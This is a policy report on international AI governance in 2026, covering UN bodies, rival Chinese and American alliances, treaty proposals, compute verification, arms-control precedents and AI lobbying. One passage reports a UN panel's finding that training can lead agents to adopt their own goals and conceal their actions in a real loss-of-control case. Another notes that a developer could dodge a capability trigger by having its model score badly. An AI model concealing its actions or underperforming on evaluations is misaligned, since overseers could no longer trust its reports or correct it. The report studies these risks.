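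The report came out on July 1, 2026, in time for the first Global Dialogue, which met in Geneva on July 6 and 7. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that participants wanted to move from abstract ethics to practical measures. According to Brookings, governments had ranked capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) as their top priority, whereas nearly every other group had chosen safety. Some participants in the Brookings meeting thought the Dialogue had given governments in the Global South their first real chance to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract.

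The Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027, while the panel has three years. A review between October 2027 and August 2028 will decide what happens to both. According to Oweke, member states could renew the two bodies, let the Dialogue negotiate agreed texts, begin work on a legal instrument, or end the UN's role altogether. Even the most ambitious of these options would start long after the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei feared a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

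### China's organisation and the American alternative

China has meanwhile built its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. On July 16, 2026, nine days after the Geneva meeting ended, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives the organization's aim as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xi presented it as an answer to the Global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended and called it a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

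The United States has organised its partners around supply chains through Pax Silica, an initiative launched in December 2025 that covers chips, rare earths and AI infrastructure. The initiative had 24 signatories after a summit in June, where the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

Countries may soon have to choose between the two camps. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reported in August that the Chinese organisation had grown to 38 signatories and that Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries they could not belong to both. Kazakhstan had joined both within about three weeks.

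Participants in the Brookings meeting were unimpressed by both projects. The Chinese organisation had no Western members and few African ones, and participants thought it offered optics more than clear commitments. Pax Silica had no public roadmap, and many of its signatories mainly wanted assurance that they would keep access to American models after the government's action against Fable 5. Several participants feared that the two projects would encourage everyone to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs. The United States and China might also end up with different standards for AI agents, which would be bad for safety because agents from one bloc can cause damage in the other.

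The two projects compete mainly over who supplies AI to the rest of the world. A country can join either without accepting any limit on dangerous models, so their growing membership is poor evidence of progress on the risks.

### Whether shared science leads to shared rules

Guterres said "We can no longer say we did not know" when the UN panel published its report, according to UN News (2026). Supporters hope that governments which accept the same facts will find it easier to accept the same rules. They usually cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which published its first assessment in 1990, two years before governments adopted the UN climate convention. Global emissions still kept rising for decades afterwards. Few governments disputed the science, but each country gained by leaving the expensive cuts to others.

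Shared science can matter more when the danger would also hit the country that takes the risk. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, joint caution becomes stable once the added danger outweighs what a country could gain by racing alone. A credible assessment could convince both governments that the danger is that large. Each would also have to know that the other was convinced, and a public report would help with this more than two secret ones. But joint acceleration would also be stable, so shared science could make restraint possible but might not bring it about.

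The three assessments work quite differently:

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Role of governments** | Help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summary | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members but do not approve the text |
| **Time between main reports** | Six to seven years | About one year | One year |
| **Faster publications** | Special reports | Short updates between editions | Thematic briefs |

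Government approval is slow, but it makes the findings harder for governments to disown. The UN's AI panel does without it in order to be faster and more independent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested a compromise in which an advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes. Governments could then have recorded their objections but not deleted findings.

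Even a yearly report may be too slow. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading models can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the length would multiply by 3.3 to 8 between annual reports. Over a six-year climate assessment cycle, even the slower rate would multiply it by more than 1,000.

The panel's thematic briefs are meant to fill the gap, and it published the first on September 21, about two months after the attack on Hugging Face. In the announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel blamed neglected cybersecurity first, but was more worried that current training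 methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety.

Two months is very fast for a UN body with members from 37 countries. The trade-off is that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel released this one as an unedited advance version. The brief also came out after METR had published its investigation from inside OpenAI. Because the panel synthesises existing research, it depends on others to investigate AI companies from the inside first.

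Secrecy makes that dependence worse. The most capable AI models may spend months inside a company before outsiders learn what they can do, whereas any government can measure carbon dioxide in the air. METR needed data on unreleased models to recognise the acceleration at Anthropic, which a panel relying on published research could easily have missed.

Companies also hold most of the evidence about safety. The UN panel reports that 91% of notable models in 2025 came from the private sector, that developers largely design the tests of their own models, and that government experts mostly receive the data developers choose to share. It concludes that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". University scientists could reach the same results as oil companies' private climate research without the companies' help, but nobody outside an AI company can repeat its tests on a model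 they can't use.

The government institutes could supply some of the missing information, because some test models before release. They could share their conclusions with the UN panel in confidence and withhold the dangerous details. Participants in the Brookings meeting suggested a similar division between what companies should tell the public and what they should tell only institutions and evaluators. Without such access, the panel can usefully tell governments what scientists have published about AI, but not how close the newest models are to a dangerous threshold.

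### One agency or many bodies

In 2023 OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international agency for superintelligence. They modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. The AI agency would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how developers deployed them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea.

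A single agency would give every frontier developer the same rules, so none could gain by moving to a laxer country. It could also concentrate scarce expertise, and governments would know whom to call in an emergency. These advantages matter most if the danger comes from a few very large projects.

In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Carnegie Endowment expects a "regime complex" of overlapping institutions with no authority above them. AI raises too many different problems for one body, and each problem needs different participants. For example, scientific assessment can include everyone, while a sensitive security agreement may work only among a few countries. Separate bodies can also start work without waiting for a treaty. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) compare this arrangement to the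 internet, which has no central governing body and keeps working when one route fails. They regard the duplication as a strength because governments can see which efforts succeed.

The Carnegie paper describes the drawbacks of having several overlapping bodies. They can leave gaps, and countries can go "forum shopping" for whichever institution suits them. Dissatisfied countries can also set up rival institutions. China's organisation, founded two years later, looks like a good example. Because nobody is in charge overall, it is hard to hold any government accountable. A speaker at the Brookings meeting thought the UN could at least coordinate the other bodies, though it could not make them cooperate.

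Duplication helps with some tasks and hurts with others. If three laboratories each miss a fault 30% of the time, for unrelated reasons, all three will miss it in only 2.7% of cases. But with a limit on dangerous training, one country's failure to enforce it may be enough for a disaster. If each of five countries had an independent 90% chance of enforcing such a limit, the chance that all five would do so would be only 59%. Research and testing therefore suit a loose network, while a hard limit on frontier models needs common rules and probably a common inspectorate.

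The agency would not need every country to join at the start. The UN panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%, so an inspectorate that both accepted would cover most of the problem. But Trump and Kratsios have rejected global governance of AI, and China has proposed nothing that would open its laboratories to foreign inspectors. The looser arrangement is prevailing by default, which does not prove that it is sufficient.

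### Countries without frontier developers

An agency limited to the two AI powers would be quicker to set up but harder for everyone else to accept. The UN panel cites an estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Oweke explains that many of them prefer the UN because they have spent years trying to change international tax and debt rules that others wrote, and would rather help write the rules for AI from the start.

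Countries that take part in the Dialogue do not necessarily have influence. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) notes that holding the Dialogue in Geneva and New York creates travel costs and visa problems for some participants. Delegations without technical staff also have to rely on others' accounts of what a model can do. According to the panel, most governments in rich countries lack such staff too.

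Capacity-building and safety overlap, so the preference for capacity-building in Geneva does not necessarily mean that poorer countries care little about the dangers. According to the panel, models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and safeguards designed elsewhere may miss local crimes such as a scam run through East African mobile money. A national institute that could test models in local languages would build skills and make people safer. It could also join the international network, as Kenya's government has.

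If governments create a central AI agency, they could share control of it as the IAEA does. The IAEA's 35-member board reserves some seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology and fills the rest by election, with a balance between regions. A similar board could give the United States and China permanent seats without letting them run the agency alone.

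## Treaty proposals and the problem of verification

No agreement between the United States and China so far limits what AI either country may build. Several groups of researchers have designed treaties that would. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and recommended a conditional treaty, which would let developers train powerful models unless inspectors found one too dangerous. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposed a worldwide cap on the computing power used for any AI system, with strict liability for the riskiest ones. The most restrictive plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would halt progress towards superintelligence,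 possibly for decades.

| | Conditional treaty | Aguirre's caps | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it limits** | Models above a compute threshold that inspectors judge too risky | Training above 10²⁷ operations and running AI above 10²⁰ operations per second | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research that advances towards superintelligence |
| **Who inspects** | Government safety institutes and accredited auditors | National regulators and an international agency, which receive reports from the chips | American and Chinese inspectors, with a joint technical body |
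| **What follows a breach** | Member states must pause the model, but the plan sets no penalty for a state that refuses | Chips lose their licence to operate, and national law applies | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project |
| **Why a state would join** | Trade and a share of the benefits of AI | Access to advanced chips and technical help | Access to AI chips, and pressure from the two powers |
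| **What happens if it leaves** | The plan has no exit terms | It loses access to advanced chips | It loses access to AI chips |

### What the three designs would do

Under the conditional treaty, crossing the compute threshold would trigger inspections. Government institutes would test the model at intervals during development, with access to its internal workings, while private auditors checked the developer's security and management. Development would stop only if the institutes found the risk unacceptable. Ideally, the same rules would cover military models. Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes set the threshold, while the other proposals they review set it between 10²¹ operations and the EU's figure of 10²⁵.

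This design disrupts development the least if models turn out to be safe, because nobody has to stop. But it relies on tests that the British institute itself says cannot certify a system as safe. Governments may not let foreigners examine the internals of their most sensitive models, so the institutes would probably also have to accept each other's results, with each power testing its own companies' models. China may not be ready to do even that. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that Beijing still has no agency with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.

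Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would set the training cap at ten times California's threshold. A distilled model's total would include the compute used to train the larger model it learned from, which closes the loophole that New York's legislators left open. The cap on speed equals the output of about 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Chip makers would build enforcement into the chips, so that each one would do a licensed amount of work and then stop until it received a new permit. Several governments could share control of the permits.

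Aguirre's proposed liability rules could take effect under national law while countries negotiate a treaty. They would cover systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability. Developers would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for any harm even if nobody had been careless, and executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its system lacked one of the three traits. Legislators could pass such rules faster than they could set up an agency, but courts act only after harm has occurred, and Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale disasters.

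MIRI's draft treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used in 2024, though people could keep using existing models. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the owner of a small cluster could not quickly break the limit.

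The threat of losing access to new chips may not keep a country in such a treaty, because it would still have its old ones. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a member leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. A country that left an AI treaty with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days, again assuming the chips run at half speed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Scrapping the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might lengthen the delay to a decade or more, but they rejected that option so that people could keep using today's AI.

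### From a goal to a claim that inspectors can check

No inspector can confirm that "nobody is building superintelligence". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) examines how to turn such goals into "concrete, checkable claims". The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, published the paper, which has Chinese and Western authors.

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The operator of a data centre might claim that no such run took place there between January 1 and March 31. If inspectors count 1,000 H100s at the site, they need no further evidence. Each chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the usual number format, so the whole site could not have exceeded 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations in those 90 days. A site with 100,000 chips could have reached 7.7 × 10²⁶, so its operator would have to support a further claim, for instance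 that the chips were used only for inference, which means running finished models for customers.

The wording also has to prevent evasion. A developer could perform 6 × 10²⁵ operations at one site, move the half-trained model and perform another 6 × 10²⁵ elsewhere. Each site's claim to have stayed below the limit would be true, so the claim has to cover the training a model received before it arrived.

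A claim about one site also doesn't cover undeclared sites. Inspectors would need a second claim, that the declared sites hold all the chips, which they could check against the manufacturers' sales records. If the manufacturers had sold five million chips and inspectors could find 98% of them, the missing 100,000 would still be enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 23 days.

CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarises *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board on what outsiders could check. According to the summary, they could soon check how much computing power a developer uses, where it is, where the training data came from and whether the developer follows safety procedures. They cannot yet reliably check what a model is capable of. This favours compute caps over the conditional treaty, which pauses a model because of its risk.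 Risk is a better reason than size for stopping a model, but rivals will find it harder to agree on whether a model is too risky.

### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches to checking claims, which they consider complementary and unequally mature.

In oversight-based verification, people check compliance by reading training code and records, interviewing staff and listening to whistleblowers. Under the MIRI draft, a developer would have to show the joint technical body all its code and data before a run above 10²² operations. Inspectors could not remove any storage device, but the body could ask for copies of the model, so the developer would have few secrets from it. Oversight is the most mature approach, since auditors and outside evaluators already work inside some companies. Its main weakness is that records can be false. The Oxford Martin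 AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that, without special tools, an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is computing. However, a whistleblower can reveal a secret site that no instrument would have found.

Proof-based verification uses cryptography to show that a particular computation took place. According to Lawfare, one party can run an agreed program on its private data and convince another that the result is genuine without showing the data. During a training run, the developer might regularly record a digital fingerprint of the model, which would not disclose the weights but would no longer match if anyone altered them. Inspectors could later pick stretches of the run at random and have a sealed computer on the premises repeat them. They would learn only whether the fingerprints matched.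 If the developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, repeating 60 of them would expose the fraud about 95% of the time.

Some recent Nvidia chips already support this kind of confidential checking for less sensitive work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects the most sensitive work to require serious investment in data centre security. Proofs also show only that a particular computation happened, so they can't reveal others that the developer leaves out of the record. Both governments also have to trust the chip that signs the record, which would be difficult for China if an American company designed it.

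Infrastructure-based verification puts measuring devices around the chips, on the network cables and power lines. These devices can distinguish training from inference because thousands of chips training a model together constantly exchange large volumes of corrections to its weights, whereas inference usually needs much less traffic between racks. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design combining network taps with controls on what information leaves the building, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. The devices could analyse the traffic on site and release only their conclusion.

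Restricting sites to inference is a promising but unproven way to limit AI training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets out how strict the checks would have to be for its author to be confident that such a site could do little training. The author knew of no prototype that met this standard. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to detect because the model spends much of the time producing answers, which looks like serving customers. New training methods that need less communication between chips would also be harder to detect.

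The Oxford report is fairly optimistic. It concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, and could check rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That would be quick for arms control but slow compared with the pace of AI development, and nobody has yet made such an effort. A treaty signed in 2027 would therefore have to begin with claims that states can check by counting chips and measuring power.

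### How much detection is enough

Governments care about verification because their own restraint depends on it. Asked whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, Vice President Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too, according to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*.

The game from the first section can show how often inspectors would have to detect breaches. Suppose the two players are states and a state that races alone gets 5, so that without penalties each would race however much it trusted the other. A treaty now imposes a penalty of 3 on any breach that inspectors detect. If they detect a breach with probability *d*, the expected penalty is 3*d*. If each state thinks the other is 80% likely to comply, complying is worth 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 and racing is worth 5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 − 3*d* = 4.4 − 3*d*. A state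 therefore does better to comply if *d* exceeds 0.4.

Inspectors could therefore miss more than half of all breaches and still make cheating a bad bet. But the result is sensitive to the other numbers:

| Change to the example | Detection needed |
|---|---|
| None | Above 40% |
| Each state is certain that the other will comply | Above 33% |
| Each state thinks the other only 50% likely to comply | Above 50% |
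| The penalty is 1.5 instead of 3 | Above 80% |
| The penalty is 1 | Even certain detection is not enough |
| Racing alone pays 8 instead of 5 | Even certain detection is not enough |

The last row is the most worrying. No ordinary sanction would deter a government that believes superintelligence would give it permanent dominance. Penalties must also arrive in time, since sanctions that take two years to agree would have little effect on a country that completed its forbidden model in the first month.

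Combining methods raises the chance of detection. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recommends using technical checks alongside intelligence services, whistleblowers and audits. If three independent methods each caught 20% of breaches, together they would catch 49%, which is enough in the example, while two would catch only 36%. But site inspections, cryptographic proofs and network taps all miss a data centre that nobody knows about, so combining them may be little better than using one alone against a secret project. Satellites, customs records and informers are better at finding such projects.

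False alarms also weaken the incentive to comply. If a complying state has a 15% chance of wrongly incurring the penalty, complying is worth 0.45 less, and the chance of detecting a violation has to rise from 40% to 55% to compensate. A treaty therefore needs a way to investigate accusations before anyone imposes sanctions. The MIRI draft includes a process for resolving disputes.

### Nuclear, chemical and biological precedents

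States have faced similar problems with weapons. How well they solved them has depended a good deal on what there was to find.

| | What inspectors can look for | What makes checking harder |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear** | Scarce radioactive materials, large plants, missiles and test explosions | Power stations also need enriched uranium |
| **Chemical** | Stockpiles, factories and traces in samples | Ordinary industry uses many of the same ingredients |
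| **Biological** | Laboratories and production equipment | Stocks can be tiny and regrown, and vaccine makers use the same equipment |
| **AI** | Specialised chips, large data centres and their electricity use | Software copies easily, algorithms improve, and the same chips serve ordinary customers |

Before a training run ends, AI has much in common with nuclear weapons. Aguirre compares computing power to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of those chips. Taiwan's disputed status complicates a treaty, but nuclear inspections offer a precedent. Taiwan accepts them under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, although it is not a party to the NPT.

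A trained AI model resembles a biological weapon because it is easy to hide and copy. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. A ban on possessing a dangerous model could fail in the same way, whereas inspectors have a much better chance of enforcing a ban on training one.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, nuclear inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared facilities but missed secret sites in its undeclared weapons programme. Governments later gave the IAEA wider powers. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. No member used this right in the convention's first 25 years, partly because an accusation is a serious diplomatic step. The MIRI draft also includes challenge inspections, but its two leading members would have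 to agree on each one. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, and any violation there would have to be detected by other means.

Dasdan compares AI with successful arms control on eight dimensions and judges the conditions for AI to be worse on most of them. An AI treaty would also have to meet a higher standard. The NPT has 191 parties and can be called a success because it probably kept the number of nuclear states down, even though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left. Scher and colleagues could not call an AI treaty a success if four countries remained outside it, because they believe that a single superintelligence could kill everyone.

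The closest precedent for a compute cap is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A numerical limit left less room for argument than a ban on "large" tests would have. But the two sides disagreed about how to estimate an explosion's size from a distance, and the treaty did not enter into force until 1990, two years after each had measured a test at the other's site. The lesson for AI is to start joint measurements early. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Preparing them would not commit either country to a limit.

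### Secrets, smaller runs and concentrated power

A company may fear that inspectors who can tell what a data centre is doing will also learn how it does it. Amodo proposes agreeing on a narrow list of claims to verify and withholding everything else, including weights, customer data and the layout of unrelated equipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lets a factory cover sensitive machinery if it can show in another way that it is complying.

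That answer works well for a compute cap, where inspectors mostly need to count chips and measure their use, but poorly for a ban on research. To tell whether a laboratory has discovered a forbidden method, inspectors have to understand the methods it uses, and the MIRI draft would let them read all the code for a medium-sized run. The draft's supporters can reply that the secrets inspectors learn would lose much of their value if nobody were allowed to build on them, but the secrets would regain that value as soon as the treaty collapsed.

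The objection that smaller runs become dangerous over time is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. After four years it would have fallen 81-fold, and the 16 unmonitored H100s that once needed four years to match a run of 10²⁴ operations would need about 18 days. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computing power at once.

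Regulators can respond by lowering the cap, as Aguirre's agency could, but each reduction brings more ordinary computers under inspection. Aguirre concedes that computing power might eventually stop being a useful measure. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body's director could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. If the cap had to fall every year, either country could weaken the treaty each time by not approving the reduction.

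This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well. They argue that inspectors could monitor it because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. But those people can think and exchange ideas without a data centre, and AI now does some of their work. The draft, from November 2025, mainly controls training. Its commentary warns that more invasive controls on running models would be necessary once AI could substantially automate AI research. A year later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. A treaty drafted today would probably have to limit how companies use their existing models, perhaps with something like Aguirre's cap on speed. Without such limits, a compute cap seems more likely to gain a few years than to halt development for decades.

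Critics also worry about who would hold the power a treaty creates. The MIRI draft would gather AI chips in monitored facilities, track researchers and give the United States and China a veto over the technical body's decisions. An authoritarian government could use the same monitoring against dissidents, and every other country would depend on two rivals for access to computing power. Aguirre admits that a system of chip permits within a single country looks much like nationalising computation.

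Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if a private company built an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some nuclear research, and they propose narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards. The argument is persuasive to readers who expect superintelligence soon, but others would have to accept a real increase in state power to prevent a danger they consider remote. The conditional treaty is easier to defend to those readers because it would halt only the models that inspectors had found too dangerous.

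## How the responses depend on each other and what blocks them together

No government has adopted any of these treaties. The responses that exist in December 2026 were mostly easier to arrange because they bind fewer actors or bind them less strictly.

| Case | Kind | Who it can bind | How fast it came | What enforces it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State laws** | Local | Developers that do business in the state | 15 months from the SB 1047 veto to the first law in force | Lawsuits by the attorney general, with small fines | Possible federal preemption |
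| **EU rules** | Local | Companies that sell in the EU | Over five years from proposal to enforcement powers | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, and orders to withdraw a model | Few staff, and an exemption for testing |
| **US federal action** | Local | American developers | Two months from Mythos to the export directive; no statute yet | Export controls | Disagreement over preemption |
| **Safety research** | Research | Nobody | Months or less for a new training method | Only developers' own interest | Weak tests and limited access |
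| **Company frameworks** | Collective | Companies that choose to take part | Ten months from the White House promises to the Seoul commitments | Reputation, and state law for some promises | Each company can rewrite its own rules |
| **Campaign to slow development** | Collective | Only the company that pauses | Hours or days for one company's pause | Nothing yet | Rivals and antitrust law |
| **US-China talks** | International | The two governments | Four months from the Beijing meeting to the agreement | Nothing | Distrust, and no agreed definition of an incident |
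| **Summits and UN bodies** | International | Nobody | Ten months from the UN panel's creation to its first report | Nothing | American opposition to global rules |
| **Treaty proposals** | International | States that join, and their developers | Not adopted | Inspections and sanctions, if states accept them | Verification and political will |

Policy responses are rarely both fast and compulsory. The EU has the strongest lasting powers but took the longest to get them. A company can pause within hours, but nobody can make it stay paused. The June export directive was both fast and compulsory, but it did not last.

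### What each kind needs from the others

A treaty that limits what models can do first needs research on how to test capabilities, because inspectors can count chips but cannot yet reliably check what a model is capable of. Laws that rely on audits need the same research, since an audit is of little use if its tests would miss the danger.

Companies that want to slow down together need a government to remove the antitrust risk. They also need some assurance that Chinese developers won't use the time to overtake them, which Congress can't provide without the Chinese government's agreement. Researchers need time, which a slowdown can give them, and access to the newest models, which a law can require companies to provide.

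These needs form a circle. Legislators hesitate to set limits without good tests, researchers can't build good tests without access, and some companies won't grant access until the law requires it. A textbook chapter, *National Governance*, divides regulation into standards, visibility (the regulator's view of what developers are doing) and compliance, which suggests that legislators could start with visibility. They could require access now and add limits as the tests improve. A rule on visibility needs no valid test of safety, since an inspector only has to check that the company let the evaluators in. Amodei's embedded evaluators, whom Parekh (2026) likens to the supervisors who work inside banks in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, would fit that order well.

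### Where the responses get in each other's way

Preemption is the clearest conflict, because a federal law could remove the state rules before its own duties took effect. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier models but sees room for preemption in more ordinary matters, such as deepfakes, content labels and child safety. The FRONTIER Act does nearly the opposite, overriding state rules on catastrophic risk and preserving state laws that protect children. Mowshowitz's division makes more sense for safety, but it would probably renew opposition from child safety advocates, whose objections had already hurt the June draft.

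Amodei's plan calls for Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety, but it also supports three export-control bills, which could make Beijing more suspicious of the talks.

Secrecy is harder to object to because it is often justified. On November 30 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen report that the attack would take an impractical amount of computing power but alarmed cryptographers enough to lead to an emergency review group. Five days later, in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies said they had restricted access to their findings. Publishing the details could help attackers, but without them outsiders cannot judge how dangerous the models have become. Sharing them with a small group of trusted specialists is a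 reasonable compromise for a narrow question like this one. It works less well for METR's evidence on the pace of research at Anthropic, because legislators and rival companies also need to know whether METR's estimate is right.

Holding a model back can have the same drawback. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. This protects the public, but independent academics can't test a model that only staff and invited evaluators may use. As companies keep their best models internal for longer, everyone else depends more on a few evaluators.

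### A waiting period, from definition to enforcement

Under Amodei's proposal, a much stronger model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build the next one. This rule is fairly simple, but it would need all four kinds of response. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Researchers would have to act first, because the wait would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and someone must define that phrase. Suppose it meant scoring at least 20% higher than the previous model on an agreed scale. A developer could train five models in a row, each 15% better than the last, and double its capability without ever waiting (1.15⁵ is about 2). The rule should therefore compare each model with the last one that went through a wait. The second model would then be 32% better and would trigger the rule. The scale would also have to be hard to cheat, since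 a developer could avoid the wait by making its model score badly.

Companies can practise in the meantime. They would need to log which model did which piece of research, and evaluators would need practice reading those logs. Anthropic's 14-day wait is useful practice for this, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) takes the short wait as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

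Congress would then have to make the wait compulsory, which would also remove the antitrust problem. The penalty would have to be large. If using a new model 75 days early is worth $5 billion to a company, even the FRONTIER Act's heaviest fine of $10 million a day would cost it only $750 million. The agency would also need the power to stop the work.

China's cooperation could come last, but the possible length of the wait would depend on it. Lifland and colleagues modelled a wait of 60 to 90 days that begins in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model, which they call a generous assumption. The median delay was about two months for the full automation of AI research and about three and a half to five months for the automation of nearly all white-collar work, though the ranges were very wide. Parekh reports that Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six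 to twelve months. If Chinese developers did not slow down at all, the wait could use up from 30% to more than 80% of that lead by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. The United States could begin the wait alone, but it could hardly double its length without an agreement.

| Who | What they would supply | When | What happens if they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Researchers** | A capability scale that is hard to cheat, and ways to recognise forbidden research | Before Congress fixes the trigger | Developers slip under the trigger, or officials apply it arbitrarily |
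| **Competing companies** | Searchable logs and access for evaluators | Now as a trial, later as a duty | Nobody can tell whether a company is really waiting |
| **Congress** | A legal duty, an agency and serious penalties | As soon as a provisional scale exists | Each company waits only as long as it thinks it can afford |
| **China's government** | A matching wait that outsiders can check | Before the wait grows much longer | The American lead limits the length of the wait |

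Failure in Congress would do the most damage. Constantin quotes Amodei saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a company that waited 90 days alone might lose its whole lead in one generation. If China refused to take part, the wait would stay short but could still be worthwhile. A poor scale would be tolerable at first if the agency could revise it quickly, but no scale would be useful unless the logs were kept honestly.

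### Money, votes and attention

The American AI industry has spent heavily on elections, largely through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim of the groups backed by OpenAI and the venture capital firm a16z as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push for them. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises The Intercept's analysis in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), puts primary spending by the two largest networks, Public First and Leading the Future, at $50.7 million. Of this, $21.3 million, or 42%, went on supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill as a member of the New York State Assembly. Bores lost in June. The money may not have decided the race, but legislators elsewhere who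 are considering similar bills will have noticed it.

The general election went worse for the industry. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) counts $250 million in combined spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs, and finds that in races where the money could have made a difference, most of it backed losers. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost. Public First called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but that conclusion is too strong, because Democrats won both chambers and many of these candidates might have lost anyway. By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and Leading the Future still reported $34 million in cash.

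*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reported that 64% of American adults held that view and 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. But a voter who finds AI frightening may still give priority to prices or health care when choosing a candidate, and election results don't show which issues decided people's votes. Politicians who do nothing about frontier models therefore run little risk of losing their seats over it.

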